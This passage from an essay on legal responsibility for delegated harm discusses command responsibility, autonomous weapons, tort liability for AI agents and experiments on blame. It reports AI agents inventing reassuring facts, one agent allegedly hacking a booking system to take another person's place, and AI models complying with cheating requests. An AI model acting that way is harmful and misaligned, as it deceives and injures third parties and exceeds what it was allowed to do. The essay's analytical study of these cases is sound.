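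In *In re Yamashita* (1946), the US Supreme Court refused by six votes to two to intervene. Chief Justice Stone reasoned that the laws of war would largely fail to protect civilians if commanders could neglect to control an invading army with impunity. A commander therefore had a duty to take measures "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances". The court held that the charge described a violation of that duty and that the commission had authority to try it, but left the military to assess the evidence.

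Justice Murphy, in dissent, objected to the charge itself. He wrote that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and were now condemning him for not having it. Justice Rutledge objected mainly to the trial, because the commission had admitted hearsay and written statements from people whom the defence couldn't question, and had refused the defence more time when the prosecution added 59 allegations as the trial opened. The US Army hanged Yamashita on 23 February 1946.

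Stone's opinion limits a commander's duty to what is within his power, so it doesn't make him liable for whatever his troops do, despite the case's reputation. If Murphy was right about the facts, the injustice was in convicting a man without establishing what had been within his power.

### Bemba's soldiers across the border

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement with its own army. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 soldiers into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup attempt. Over the next four and a half months they murdered, raped and looted. Bemba spent most of this time at his headquarters in Congo. In March 2016 an ICC trial chamber convicted him as a military commander under Article 28 and later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

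Bemba responded to the crimes by setting up an inquiry, warning his troops in a speech, writing to a UN representative, and putting seven soldiers on trial for looting. The trial judges thought these steps grossly inadequate. The seven soldiers had low ranks and the goods they had taken were worth little. The judges also found that Bemba had acted partly to protect his movement's reputation, and they listed what he could have done instead, such as withdrawing the troops earlier.

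On 8 June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority first removed some individual crimes from the case because the charges had not properly covered them. It then held that the trial judges had been wrong about the measures he took, because they had not given enough weight to the difficulty of investigating crimes in a foreign country or properly considered his claim that he had written to that country's prime minister about an investigation. Wanting to protect his movement's reputation did not by itself make his measures inadequate. A commander doesn't have to take every conceivable measure, and a court can't show that he acted unreasonably by listing in hindsight what else he might have tried.

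Bemba had spent ten years in custody by the time of the appeal judgment. Judges Monageng and Hofmański dissented and would have upheld the conviction. They thought the evidence showed that he could have done far more, and they accused the majority of abandoning the deference that appeal judges owe to the findings of judges who heard the witnesses.

The majority was right that a list of untried measures proves little by itself. But its sympathy for a commander far from his troops is risky, because Bemba chose to send soldiers abroad while he stayed at home. If the law requires less of him because of that distance, he benefits from a difficulty he helped create.

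### Guilty of the crime or of neglecting a duty

Lawyers disagree about what a commander convicted under this doctrine is guilty of. If his soldiers murdered prisoners, he may be guilty of murder, or only of failing to supervise his soldiers.

Article 28's wording supports the first answer. It makes commanders "criminally responsible for crimes" that their forces committed, and it appears among the statute's general principles of criminal law, separately from the crimes. But murder normally requires intent, whereas a commander can be convicted because he should have known about the crimes. Calling him a murderer for an oversight seems unfair both to him and to the victims of people who meant to kill.

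The duty to punish raises a further difficulty, because a failure to punish comes after the crime and so can't have caused it, although it may encourage later crimes.

The second answer avoids both problems. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia moved towards it in several cases, describing the commander's offence as a failure of duty. Its sentences could be light as a result. Enver Hadžihasanović, a senior Bosnian army commander, received three and a half years on appeal in 2008. The drawback is that "neglect of duty" sounds like a matter for an internal disciplinary board, even if hundreds of people died because of it.

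Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law uses both answers. A commander who knowingly lets subordinates commit a crime faces the same punishment as they do. A commander who negligently fails to supervise them commits a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of three years. The penalty therefore depends on the commander's own fault. The criminal lawyer Darryl Robinson defends the first answer in "A Justification of Command Responsibility" (2017), arguing that serious negligence by someone in charge of armed forces is blameworthy enough to make him an accessory to their crimes. An accessory can deserve less punishment than the person who committed the crime, so Robinson's account also distinguishes the commander's blame from the subordinate's.

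On either answer, the soldier's guilt is no defence for the commander. Command responsibility depends on that guilt, because a commander can have failed to prevent or punish a crime only if a soldier committed one.

### Wide freedom and lost control

Many armies practise mission command, in which an officer sets an objective and lets subordinates decide how to reach it, because communications fail in war and the people on the spot usually know more. Such an order is as open as "Sell my stock by Friday", but it doesn't release the officer from responsibility. He can still ask for reports, forbid a method, remove a lieutenant or send a case to a court-martial. Command responsibility concerns those powers, so he still has a duty to supervise even when his subordinates have wide discretion. He may even need to check more, because he no longer knows in advance what they will do.

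Losing those powers does release him. In the *Čelebići* case (2001), the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Command responsibility therefore depends on what the superior could have done, whereas the test in employment law is whether the principal had the right to direct the work, even if he never used it. A warlord can have effective control without official rank, and a general lacks it if everybody ignores his orders.

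Hadžihasanović's appeal shows the difference. The trial judges had also convicted him over crimes by the El Mujahedin detachment, including the beheading of a prisoner. The detachment consisted mostly of foreign volunteers and was formally under his command. The appeal judges overturned that part of the conviction because, although the detachment fought alongside his army when it wanted to, he could have controlled it only by attacking it as though it were an enemy.

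The rule is fair to a commander who lost control through enemy action or mutiny, but too generous to one who deliberately avoided having it, for example by arming a militia and cutting off contact. He may not be liable under Article 28 if he had no effective control when the crimes were about to happen. He may still be an accomplice if he knew what the militia would do, and he is certainly to blame for arming it.

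### A weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. The doctrine seems suited to their mistakes because a commander who deploys one leaves it the same sort of discretion that soldiers have under mission command, but it requires a crime by a subordinate. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and no court can find that a machine had either. If an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered, as in Sparrow's example, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

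In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot commit the crime that command responsibility requires of a subordinate. It also argued that commanders might be unable to predict or stop an attack in time, and that the duty to punish makes no sense for a machine. It concluded that states should ban fully autonomous weapons.

Others would adapt the doctrine. Peter Margulies, a US law professor, would treat the weapon roughly as a subordinate and define what supervising it involves. His standard, "dynamic diligence", would require people who understand the risks of machine learning to assess the weapon frequently, adjust how it works with its operators, and set limits such as how long and how far it can operate. A commander who neglected this supervision would be liable for what the weapon did.

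Margulies's standard describes careful command well, but it is harder to justify as an interpretation of Article 28, which refers to crimes committed by "forces" and "subordinates". Thompson Chengeta, a specialist in international law, argues that command responsibility governs relations between human beings and can't apply between a person and a weapon. Criminal courts are also supposed to resolve doubts about a definition in the defendant's favour, so a commander would have a strong argument against extending the word "subordinate" to cover a drone.

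Prosecutors could instead treat the human operator as the subordinate. If an operator launches a weapon knowing that it will hit a village, the operator has committed a crime, and the commander who let it happen is responsible in the usual way. This needs no change in the law, but it doesn't help where the operator was only careless, because the ICC usually requires more than carelessness from the person who commits the crime. Oddly, this means the court can convict a negligent commander under Article 28 only if a subordinate did something worse than negligence.

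If the commander's real offence is neglecting a duty, the obstacle looks less fundamental. Legislators could make it a crime to be seriously negligent in supervising an autonomous weapon that then kills people the law protects. The prosecution would have to prove what the commander neglected and what resulted, but would not have to prove that the machine committed a crime. The offence would rightly exclude a commander who took every reasonable precaution, since he would have done nothing wrong.

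Rebecca Crootof, a US law professor, proposes a different remedy in "War Torts" (2016). The state that uses the weapon would have to pay for serious violations of the laws of war whether or not any individual was at fault, so victims would be compensated even when the commander was careful. This would be hard to enforce because states are largely immune from claims in each other's courts and seldom volunteer to pay. It wouldn't replace criminal liability, since a state can owe damages for the same attack that sends a negligent officer to prison.

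### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafts the text for these discussions. Its *Rolling text* of December 2025 provides that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It also requires states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command.

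Those words rule out blaming the weapon, but they don't identify who is to blame. The draft's provisions on control may do more for accountability. They call on states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. States should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and be able to deactivate it in time. A commander under such limits would find it hard to plead that he had no effective control.

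Campaigners wanted stronger wording than the draft's requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) insists that accountability is possible only with "meaningful human control". The draft's phrase leaves more room to decide that a particular context needs very little human control.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair told a preparatory meeting that it included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose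 its own methods of human control.

The review conference in Geneva that November had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. It works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

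Løvold (2026) describes the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter article that openly favours a treaty. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

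The experts now have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward, according to JURIST. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Even a binding instrument might not make it easier to prosecute a commander. The draft places its duties mainly on states, and only ICC members, which do not include the United States or Russia, can amend Article 28.

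## Who can foresee and prevent the harm

A commander's guilt depends largely on what he could have known and what he could have done about it. People who disagree about whether the shop's owner or the developer should answer for an AI agent's lie also often disagree about how much each could have foreseen and how hard it would have been for each to prevent it.

### Foreseeing the act and foreseeing the type of harm

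Whether the lie was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Nobody could have foreseen the exact sentence about the inspector, but testing might have shown that the agent sometimes invents reassuring facts. Anyone can predict that software will sometimes cost somebody money, but a description that broad would make every harm foreseeable.

Courts usually require the defendant to have been able to foresee the type of harm, but don't require the details to have been foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight took a lamp to explore the hole, the lamp fell in, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords ruled for the boy because burns were a foreseeable result of a child playing with a lamp.

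A year later the Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* the other way. A lid slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. His employer could have foreseen that a falling lid might splash someone, but not that this lid would react with the heat. The judges treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so he lost. If they had described the harm as "burns from the vat", he might have won.

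Each side will pick the description of the harm that suits it. A sensible way to choose between the descriptions is to consider what a precaution would have had to catch. A check that compares claims about the goods with the owner's records would stop an invented warranty as well as an invented inspector, so the developer's failure to think of inspectors doesn't help its case. If the agent had altered the records, that check would have been useless, and the developer could more fairly call this a different kind of harm.

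Gabriel Weil, a US law professor, argues that some AI behaviour still falls outside negligence law because developers can neither predict nor prevent it with current science. If no precaution would have worked, a court can't say that the developer should have taken one. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a developer may be careless in releasing a model at all if it knows that a substantial risk remains. One authority for this is *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid remarked that if a club can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers claimed instead to have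 taken reasonable precautions.

The reply works well for large risks. But the cricket club won its case because balls so rarely reached the road, and a developer whose agent had never lied in a million test conversations could make the same argument.

The type of harm can also help to prove causation. Suppose the developer carelessly skipped a round of tests. The buyer has to show that those tests would have prevented this lie, which is hard with a model whose workings nobody can trace. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a naval hospital prescribed a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a lung disease. It was uncertain whether the normal dose would have killed her too. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes one type of accident more likely, and that type of accident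 then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it.

### A worked example

Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. Economists call this party the least-cost avoider. To identify it, they add the cost of each precaution to the harm still expected with that precaution in place.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each sale the AI agent handles has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, such as a warehouse fire after a buyer relies on a false safety claim. The expected harm is $2,000 a sale. The owner could halve the risk by reviewing every message before it goes out, which takes $500 worth of time a sale. The developer could add a confirmation step that costs $5 a sale and cuts the risk to 0.5%. The agent would hold back any claim about the goods that it can't trace to the owner's files until the owner approves it. If the owner also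 reviewed every message, the risk would fall to 0.25%.

| Precaution | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Total | Total if only the owner knows of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 2% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Owner's review only | $500 | 1% | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Developer's step only | $5 | 0.5% | $500 | $505 | $2,005 |
| Both | $505 | 0.25% | $250 | $755 | $1,505 |

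The developer's step on its own is the cheapest option, at $505. Adding the owner's review would cost another $500 and prevent only $250 of expected harm. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947 under which it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. An owner who relies on the developer's step and doesn't read every message is therefore not negligent under this test.

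The $5 figure is the most open to doubt, because every interruption takes up the owner's time. At $5, though, the step could work much less well than the example assumes and still be a better choice than the review, as long as it brings the risk below about 1.5%.

The only change in the last column is that the owner's files contain an inspection certificate, which the owner alone knows belongs to an earlier batch of heaters. The agent finds the certificate and the step lets the claim through, so the risk stays at 2% and the $5 is wasted. The owner's review is now the cheapest precaution in the table. Telling the agent about the certificate would be cheaper still, and an owner who didn't is the obvious person to hold responsible.

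The least-cost avoider can therefore differ from one harm to the next, even with the same agent and the same shop. People also differ in how much they can do to protect themselves. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car, and could have taken some precautions, with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in their treatment and could have taken none.

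### When the responsible party cannot pay

The threat of damages deters only people who have something to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000, since they lose everything either way.

Suppose the shop's owner has $30,000 and the agent has no confirmation step. The review is worth doing, because it costs $500 and prevents $1,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, however, the owner expects to pay $600 a sale without the review (2% of $30,000) and $300 with it, so the owner would lose money by spending $500 to save $300. Under a negligence rule, an owner who reviews the messages has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so the $500 saves the full $600. An owner with less than $25,000 would skip the review under either rule.

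Shavell proved this more generally. A lack of assets weakens both rules, but it weakens negligence less, because under negligence proper care removes liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. Shavell's model treats care as effort, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found the opposite ranking when care costs money. Even if the owner's $500 were a cash expense, negligence would still do better at these figures, so the ranking probably depends on how the model is set up.

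An owner with few assets also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for full cover would be $2,000 a sale, and $1,400 of that would cover the $70,000 that the owner doesn't have and so could never be made to pay. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, but this encourages care only if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge them accordingly. An insurer could easily check that the confirmation step is switched on, but it would struggle to tell whether the owner reads the messages or just clicks. If it can't tell, an insured owner may take less care than an uninsured one, who stands to lose $30,000.

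The law could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude people who ought to be allowed to take part. A small shop might be able to afford the $505 that a sale costs on average without having $100,000 in the bank. Another remedy is to extend liability to someone richer who can influence what happens. This gives an economic reason to make employers pay for their employees' wrongs, and it applies to developers too if they can make the agent safer.

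### Moving the loss by contract

If the owner and the developer can bargain, it may not matter much which of them the law holds liable. Suppose the owner is liable and this time has plenty of money. The confirmation step would reduce the owner's costs from $1,500 a sale to $500, so the owner would pay up to $1,000 for a feature that costs the developer $5. If the developer were liable instead, it would also add the step, and would raise its price by about $505.

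But an owner who thinks the agent never lies won't pay even $5 for the step. The developer also usually writes the contract. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, claims that the leading developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that can do little to test the models. If such a business can't pay, the injured person bears the loss, and the developer had no financial reason to add the step.

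The injured person usually has no say in these contracts. The buyer agreed to buy heaters, but not to the terms on which the owner uses the agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a user in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That person could not have bargained with the user or the developer for a safer agent. If outsiders had no claim, an owner and a developer could agree to skip both precautions, which would save them $5 a sale and leave strangers with $2,000 of expected harm. They can agree on who reimburses whom, but their contract can't waive a stranger's right to sue.

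### Organisations that overrule their professionals

Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Torts, Expertise, and Authority*, studied a delegate whose decisions the principal can overrule. Their example is the managed care organisation, an American health insurer that reviews doctors' treatment decisions. It can refuse to pay for treatment it does not consider "medically necessary", which often determines what treatment a seriously ill patient gets. Most of the doctors are independent contractors, so the insurer was generally not liable for their negligence. Other rules largely protected it from claims about its own refusals to pay.

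In Arlen and MacLeod's model, the doctor decides how much effort to put into keeping up with medicine, and the insurer decides how often to overrule the doctor. A contract can't set either in advance. Doctors rarely make mistakes on purpose, but they make more mistakes if they have stopped reading the journals. If the insurer isn't liable for its bad decisions, it has a financial reason to overrule the doctor too often. The doctor's studying then matters less, since it helps only the patients whose treatment the doctor decides. Arlen and MacLeod conclude that both the doctor and the insurer need to be liable for their own negligence.

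The result changes if the insurer and the doctor can penalise each other by contract for negligence. It then makes no difference which of them pays the patient for the doctor's mistakes, provided the doctor has enough money. If the doctor doesn't, it is better to make the insurer liable, even though the doctor is an independent contractor. Arlen and MacLeod (2003), in *Malpractice Liability for Physicians and Managed Care Organizations*, explain that even patients who foresee the risks can't use their own contracts to secure care that depends on what doctors and insurers do after everyone has signed.

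For an AI agent, the argument supports making the deployer liable for how it overrules or configures the agent, and the developer liable for how well it prepared the agent. The agent can't pay any damages itself, which seems to favour making the deployer liable. But nobody can give software a financial reason to study, as the insurer can with a doctor. The developer does the equivalent of studying by training and testing the model.

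### Negligence or strict liability for developers

Even with the confirmation step, each sale carries $500 of expected harm. Under a negligence rule the victims bear it, because the developer has taken reasonable care, while under strict liability the developer pays. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders.

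The main economic argument for strict liability concerns how often people use AI agents. Suppose the agent saves the owner $300 of work on each sale but costs $505 in precautions and expected harm. The owner should then sell the heaters in person. Under strict liability, the developer would charge enough to cover the $505, so the owner would sell in person. Under negligence, the price has to cover only the $5 precaution, so the owner uses the agent and everyone together is $205 worse off.

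Ramakrishnan objects that this leaves out benefits for which nobody pays the developer. If each sale also brought other people $400 of such benefits, the agent would be worth using after all, but strict liability would discourage its use. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely a chatbot should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, it would make the chatbot refuse far too often. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to suppress answers about doses. The objection is more convincing for chatbots that give out information than for agents that sell heaters, because the people who benefit from a sale mostly pay for it.

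Herbosch also takes seriously AI's complexity, its opacity and the benefits that its makers aren't paid for, but thinks these call for targeted changes to existing law rather than a new system. Courts might not go further anyway. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges see AI as socially useful. Victims would have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while there is little agreement on what reasonable care means. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

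Current negligence law would do little for the buyer of the heaters, because US law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a famous stock trader who carelessly lets a pet parrot escape. Someone hears the parrot say clever-sounding things about the market, acts on them and loses money, but can't sue the trader. The same rule applies when a developer carelessly releases an AI agent that then defrauds a customer.

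Ramakrishnan would change this in two ways. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. When a model has plainly malfunctioned, a jury could infer from this alone that the developer was careless. These changes would give the buyer a realistic claim but, as Ramakrishnan accepts, would also bring negligence closer to strict liability.

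The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states, would impose strict liability only for catastrophes, such as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. The bill applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and they could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously. Deployers and users would be exempt from this liability but not from other laws, and any contract that made them reimburse the developer would be void. For models whose weights the developer has published, the bill covers only "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes, so lawyers could still argue about how to describe the harm.

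Developers are also most likely to run out of money in a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The first three columns below describe the safety programmes it could choose from, and the last two show what each would cost.

| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Cost plus all expected harm | Cost to the developer under strict liability |
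|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for everyone together, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would give it a significant incentive to choose the advanced or the comprehensive programme. The figures support this only for the advanced programme. If courts accepted that programme as reasonable care, the developer could avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to lose. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

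Neither rule is enough for harms on this scale. Ramakrishnan reaches the same conclusion by a different argument and calls for government or independent experts to check developers' safety work in advance. The model bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold minimum assets, so victims could win in court and still recover only a small part of their losses.

### The missing figures

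Resolving real disputes requires measured numbers in place of the invented ones. The most useful would be rates of harm for the same model with and without a confirmation step, with wider and narrower permissions, and on different kinds of task. Lists of incidents can't supply these rates because they leave out the total number of cases. Ten false safety claims in a thousand sales is a much higher rate than ten in ten million.

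It would also help to know how well safeguards work and how much of a burden they are, including how long users take to answer a request for confirmation and how often they approve without reading. A deployer could switch on the confirmation step for a randomly chosen half of its sales and compare the results. If the risk was 2% without the step and 0.5% with it, about a thousand sales in each half would probably show the difference. If the agent lied only once in 5,000 sales, and the step cut that to once in 50,000, the deployer would need something like 100,000 sales in each half. No shop has that many, but a developer or a large marketplace might.

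Those companies have mixed reasons to investigate. Evidence of careful testing can help a developer in court, but as Ramakrishnan notes, it can also help a victim prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. A developer that publishes a model's weights, and so keeps no logs of how people use it, may be harder to sue than one that runs the model itself. Regulators would probably have to require the records. If the records showed that a step costing a few dollars prevents most of the harm, there would be a strong case for holding developers responsible when they skip it. If most of the harm came from unusual permissions, or from facts that only the owner knew, more of the responsibility would belong with deployers and owners.

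## How people assign blame when a task has been delegated

Economists have studied how people react when a delegate does harm since about 2010, using games played for real money. More recently, psychologists have used invented stories about AI agents. In most of these experiments, people blame a principal who leaves a harmful choice to someone else less than one who makes it personally. Some of the experiments also help to answer the separate question of whether the principal deserves less blame.

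### Leaving an unfair choice to someone else

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had principals repeatedly either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when hired delegates decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals can avoid making a selfish choice themselves by hiring a delegate who will make it for them.

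*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether recipients would also punish the principal less for delegating. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. The principal could split 20 points equally or choose an unfair split that gave the principal and a second player nine points each and the two recipients one point each. The principal could also delegate the decision to the second player, who couldn't refuse it. One of the recipients could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others. A point was worth about $2.40.

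The recipients set their deductions in advance for every possible outcome. On average, they took 4.27 points from a principal who personally chose the unfair split. When a delegate chose the unfair split, the recipients took an average of 1.31 points from the principal and 3.96 from the delegate.

Principals seem to have expected this. When recipients could punish by making deductions, 56% of principals delegated, compared with 17% when recipients couldn't. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, because enough delegates chose the unfair split. When other students played ten rounds, recipients didn't become harsher on principals who delegated, and the share of principals delegating rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

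Much of this shift is defensible. About 60% of the delegates chose the fair split, so a principal who delegated gave the recipients a reasonable chance of equal treatment, while one who chose the unfair split directly gave them none. But the recipients also punished principals for bad luck, taking 1.31 points from a principal whose delegate was unfair and 0.24 from one whose delegate was fair, although both principals had done the same thing.

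### A delegate with no fair option

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed to explain the deductions by measuring a player's responsibility for the unfair split as the extent to which the player's own action made it more likely. Given what participants believed about each other, handing over the decision barely changed the chance of an unfair split, so the measure assigns 98% of the responsibility to a delegate who then chooses that split. The measure predicted the deductions better than either the inequality of the outcome or the unkindness of each player's intentions.

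Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman ran an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that is a hard test for the Zurich measure. The principal could divide $20 equally among four people, or give $9 each to herself and a second player, $2 to one recipient and nothing to the other. If she delegated, the second player could choose only which of the two recipients got nothing. Delegating therefore made an unfair outcome certain, and everyone in the group knew it. Under the Zurich measure, the delegate bears no responsibility. In another version, he only pressed a button that made a computer choose which recipient got nothing.

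The table compares these versions with the Zurich experiment, including a variant in which the principal could leave the decision to a die roll instead of a person.

| Experiment | What was left to the delegate | Taken from the principal: unfair in person | Taken from the principal: unfair after delegating | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher, main version (points) | Whether to be fair | 4.27 | 1.31 | 69% |
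| Bartling and Fischbacher, die (points) | No delegate: the die was unfair 40% of the time | 4.64 | 2.98 | 36% |
| Oexl, with a choice (dollars) | Which recipient got nothing | 2.58 | 1.92 | 26% |
| Oexl, button only (dollars) | Nothing | 2.17 | 1.64 | 24% |

The principal's penalty fell by about a quarter when the delegate was powerless, whether he chose the victim or only pressed a button. That part of the shift can't depend on the delegate's discretion. It looks like an effect of distance, because someone else now stands between the principal and the person harmed. The evidence from the button version is weaker because it had only 32 recipients, compared with 81 in the other version.

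The amount recipients took from the delegate did depend on his discretion. When he chose the victim, they took $1.72 from him, up from $0.95 when the principal had been unfair in person. When he pressed the button, the amount rose only from $1.06 to $1.20, which could easily be due to chance. So a delegate can attract blame by making a choice that doesn't affect whether the outcome is fair.

The fall was far larger in Zurich, where the delegate could have prevented the unfair outcome. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants and stakes, but it suggests that distance alone somewhat reduces the blame placed on the principal, and that giving the delegate real discretion reduces it much more.

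Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, also found an effect of distance. A principal could share $10 with a poorer player directly, or first take some or all of it from an intermediary, who then had to share what was left. Even when the principal took all $10, leaving the intermediary nothing to pass on, observers punished the principal less than for keeping the $10 in a direct division.

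These games may not measure blame. A player might see nothing immoral in an unequal split and deduct money for another reason, such as envy. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, therefore asked people directly how blameworthy the parties were in stories about legislatures that delegate policy to government agencies. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency, even if the agency had no power to change the outcome.

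Using an intermediary can also backfire. In an experiment by Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, a spokesperson sometimes announced the principal's decision. Where there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair decision than when the principal did, partly because of how the spokesperson delivered the news. A spokesperson has discretion over the wording but not the decision, and recipients seem to have recognized the difference.

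### Giving a machine a goal instead of a rule

The principals in these games handed over a decision, whereas someone who uses an AI system gives it an instruction and can choose how much to spell out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, varied how much people could spell out. In their first study, 597 people in the United States reported ten die rolls that they saw in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

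Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. Others had to delegate the reports to a program. Among those who wrote an explicit rule for each possible roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. The share fell to about half among those who picked examples to train the program, and to about 15% among those who only set a goal by turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 people, everyone except the group assigned to report its own rolls could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and their results were very similar to those in the first study.

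Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating. To write a rule that reports a roll of two as a six, people have to admit to themselves that they are cheating. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and plausibly deny having wanted it to lie.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so about 14% of people turning it at random would have counted as honest. Someone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. So there is good evidence that people cheat more when they can set a goal, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how cheating is counted.

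Another of their studies is closer to how people use AI agents. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human delegate and for an AI model. The participants judged that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules, although outside raters put it at 40%. Most participants asked for honest reports, and participants didn't ask for significantly more cheating from the AI model than from the human. This counts against the idea that people turn vague and dishonest whenever a machine makes it possible.

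When the person delegating the task wanted full cheating, about half the human delegates refused, even though they earned more by obeying, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024, so current models may refuse more often. A strongly worded ban on cheating at that particular task, placed in the user's part of the prompt, worked best. It usually reduced the cheating without eliminating it.

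A shop owner who hopes a human salesman will lie takes a risk, because the salesman may have scruples. An owner who uses a model like the ones in this study gives up that check on dishonesty, perhaps without thinking about it.

### Blaming the user, the AI agent and the developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) measured whom people blame when an AI agent picks a harmful method, which none of these studies of instructions did. In its story, which closely resembles the sale of the heaters, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants in the UK and the US rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

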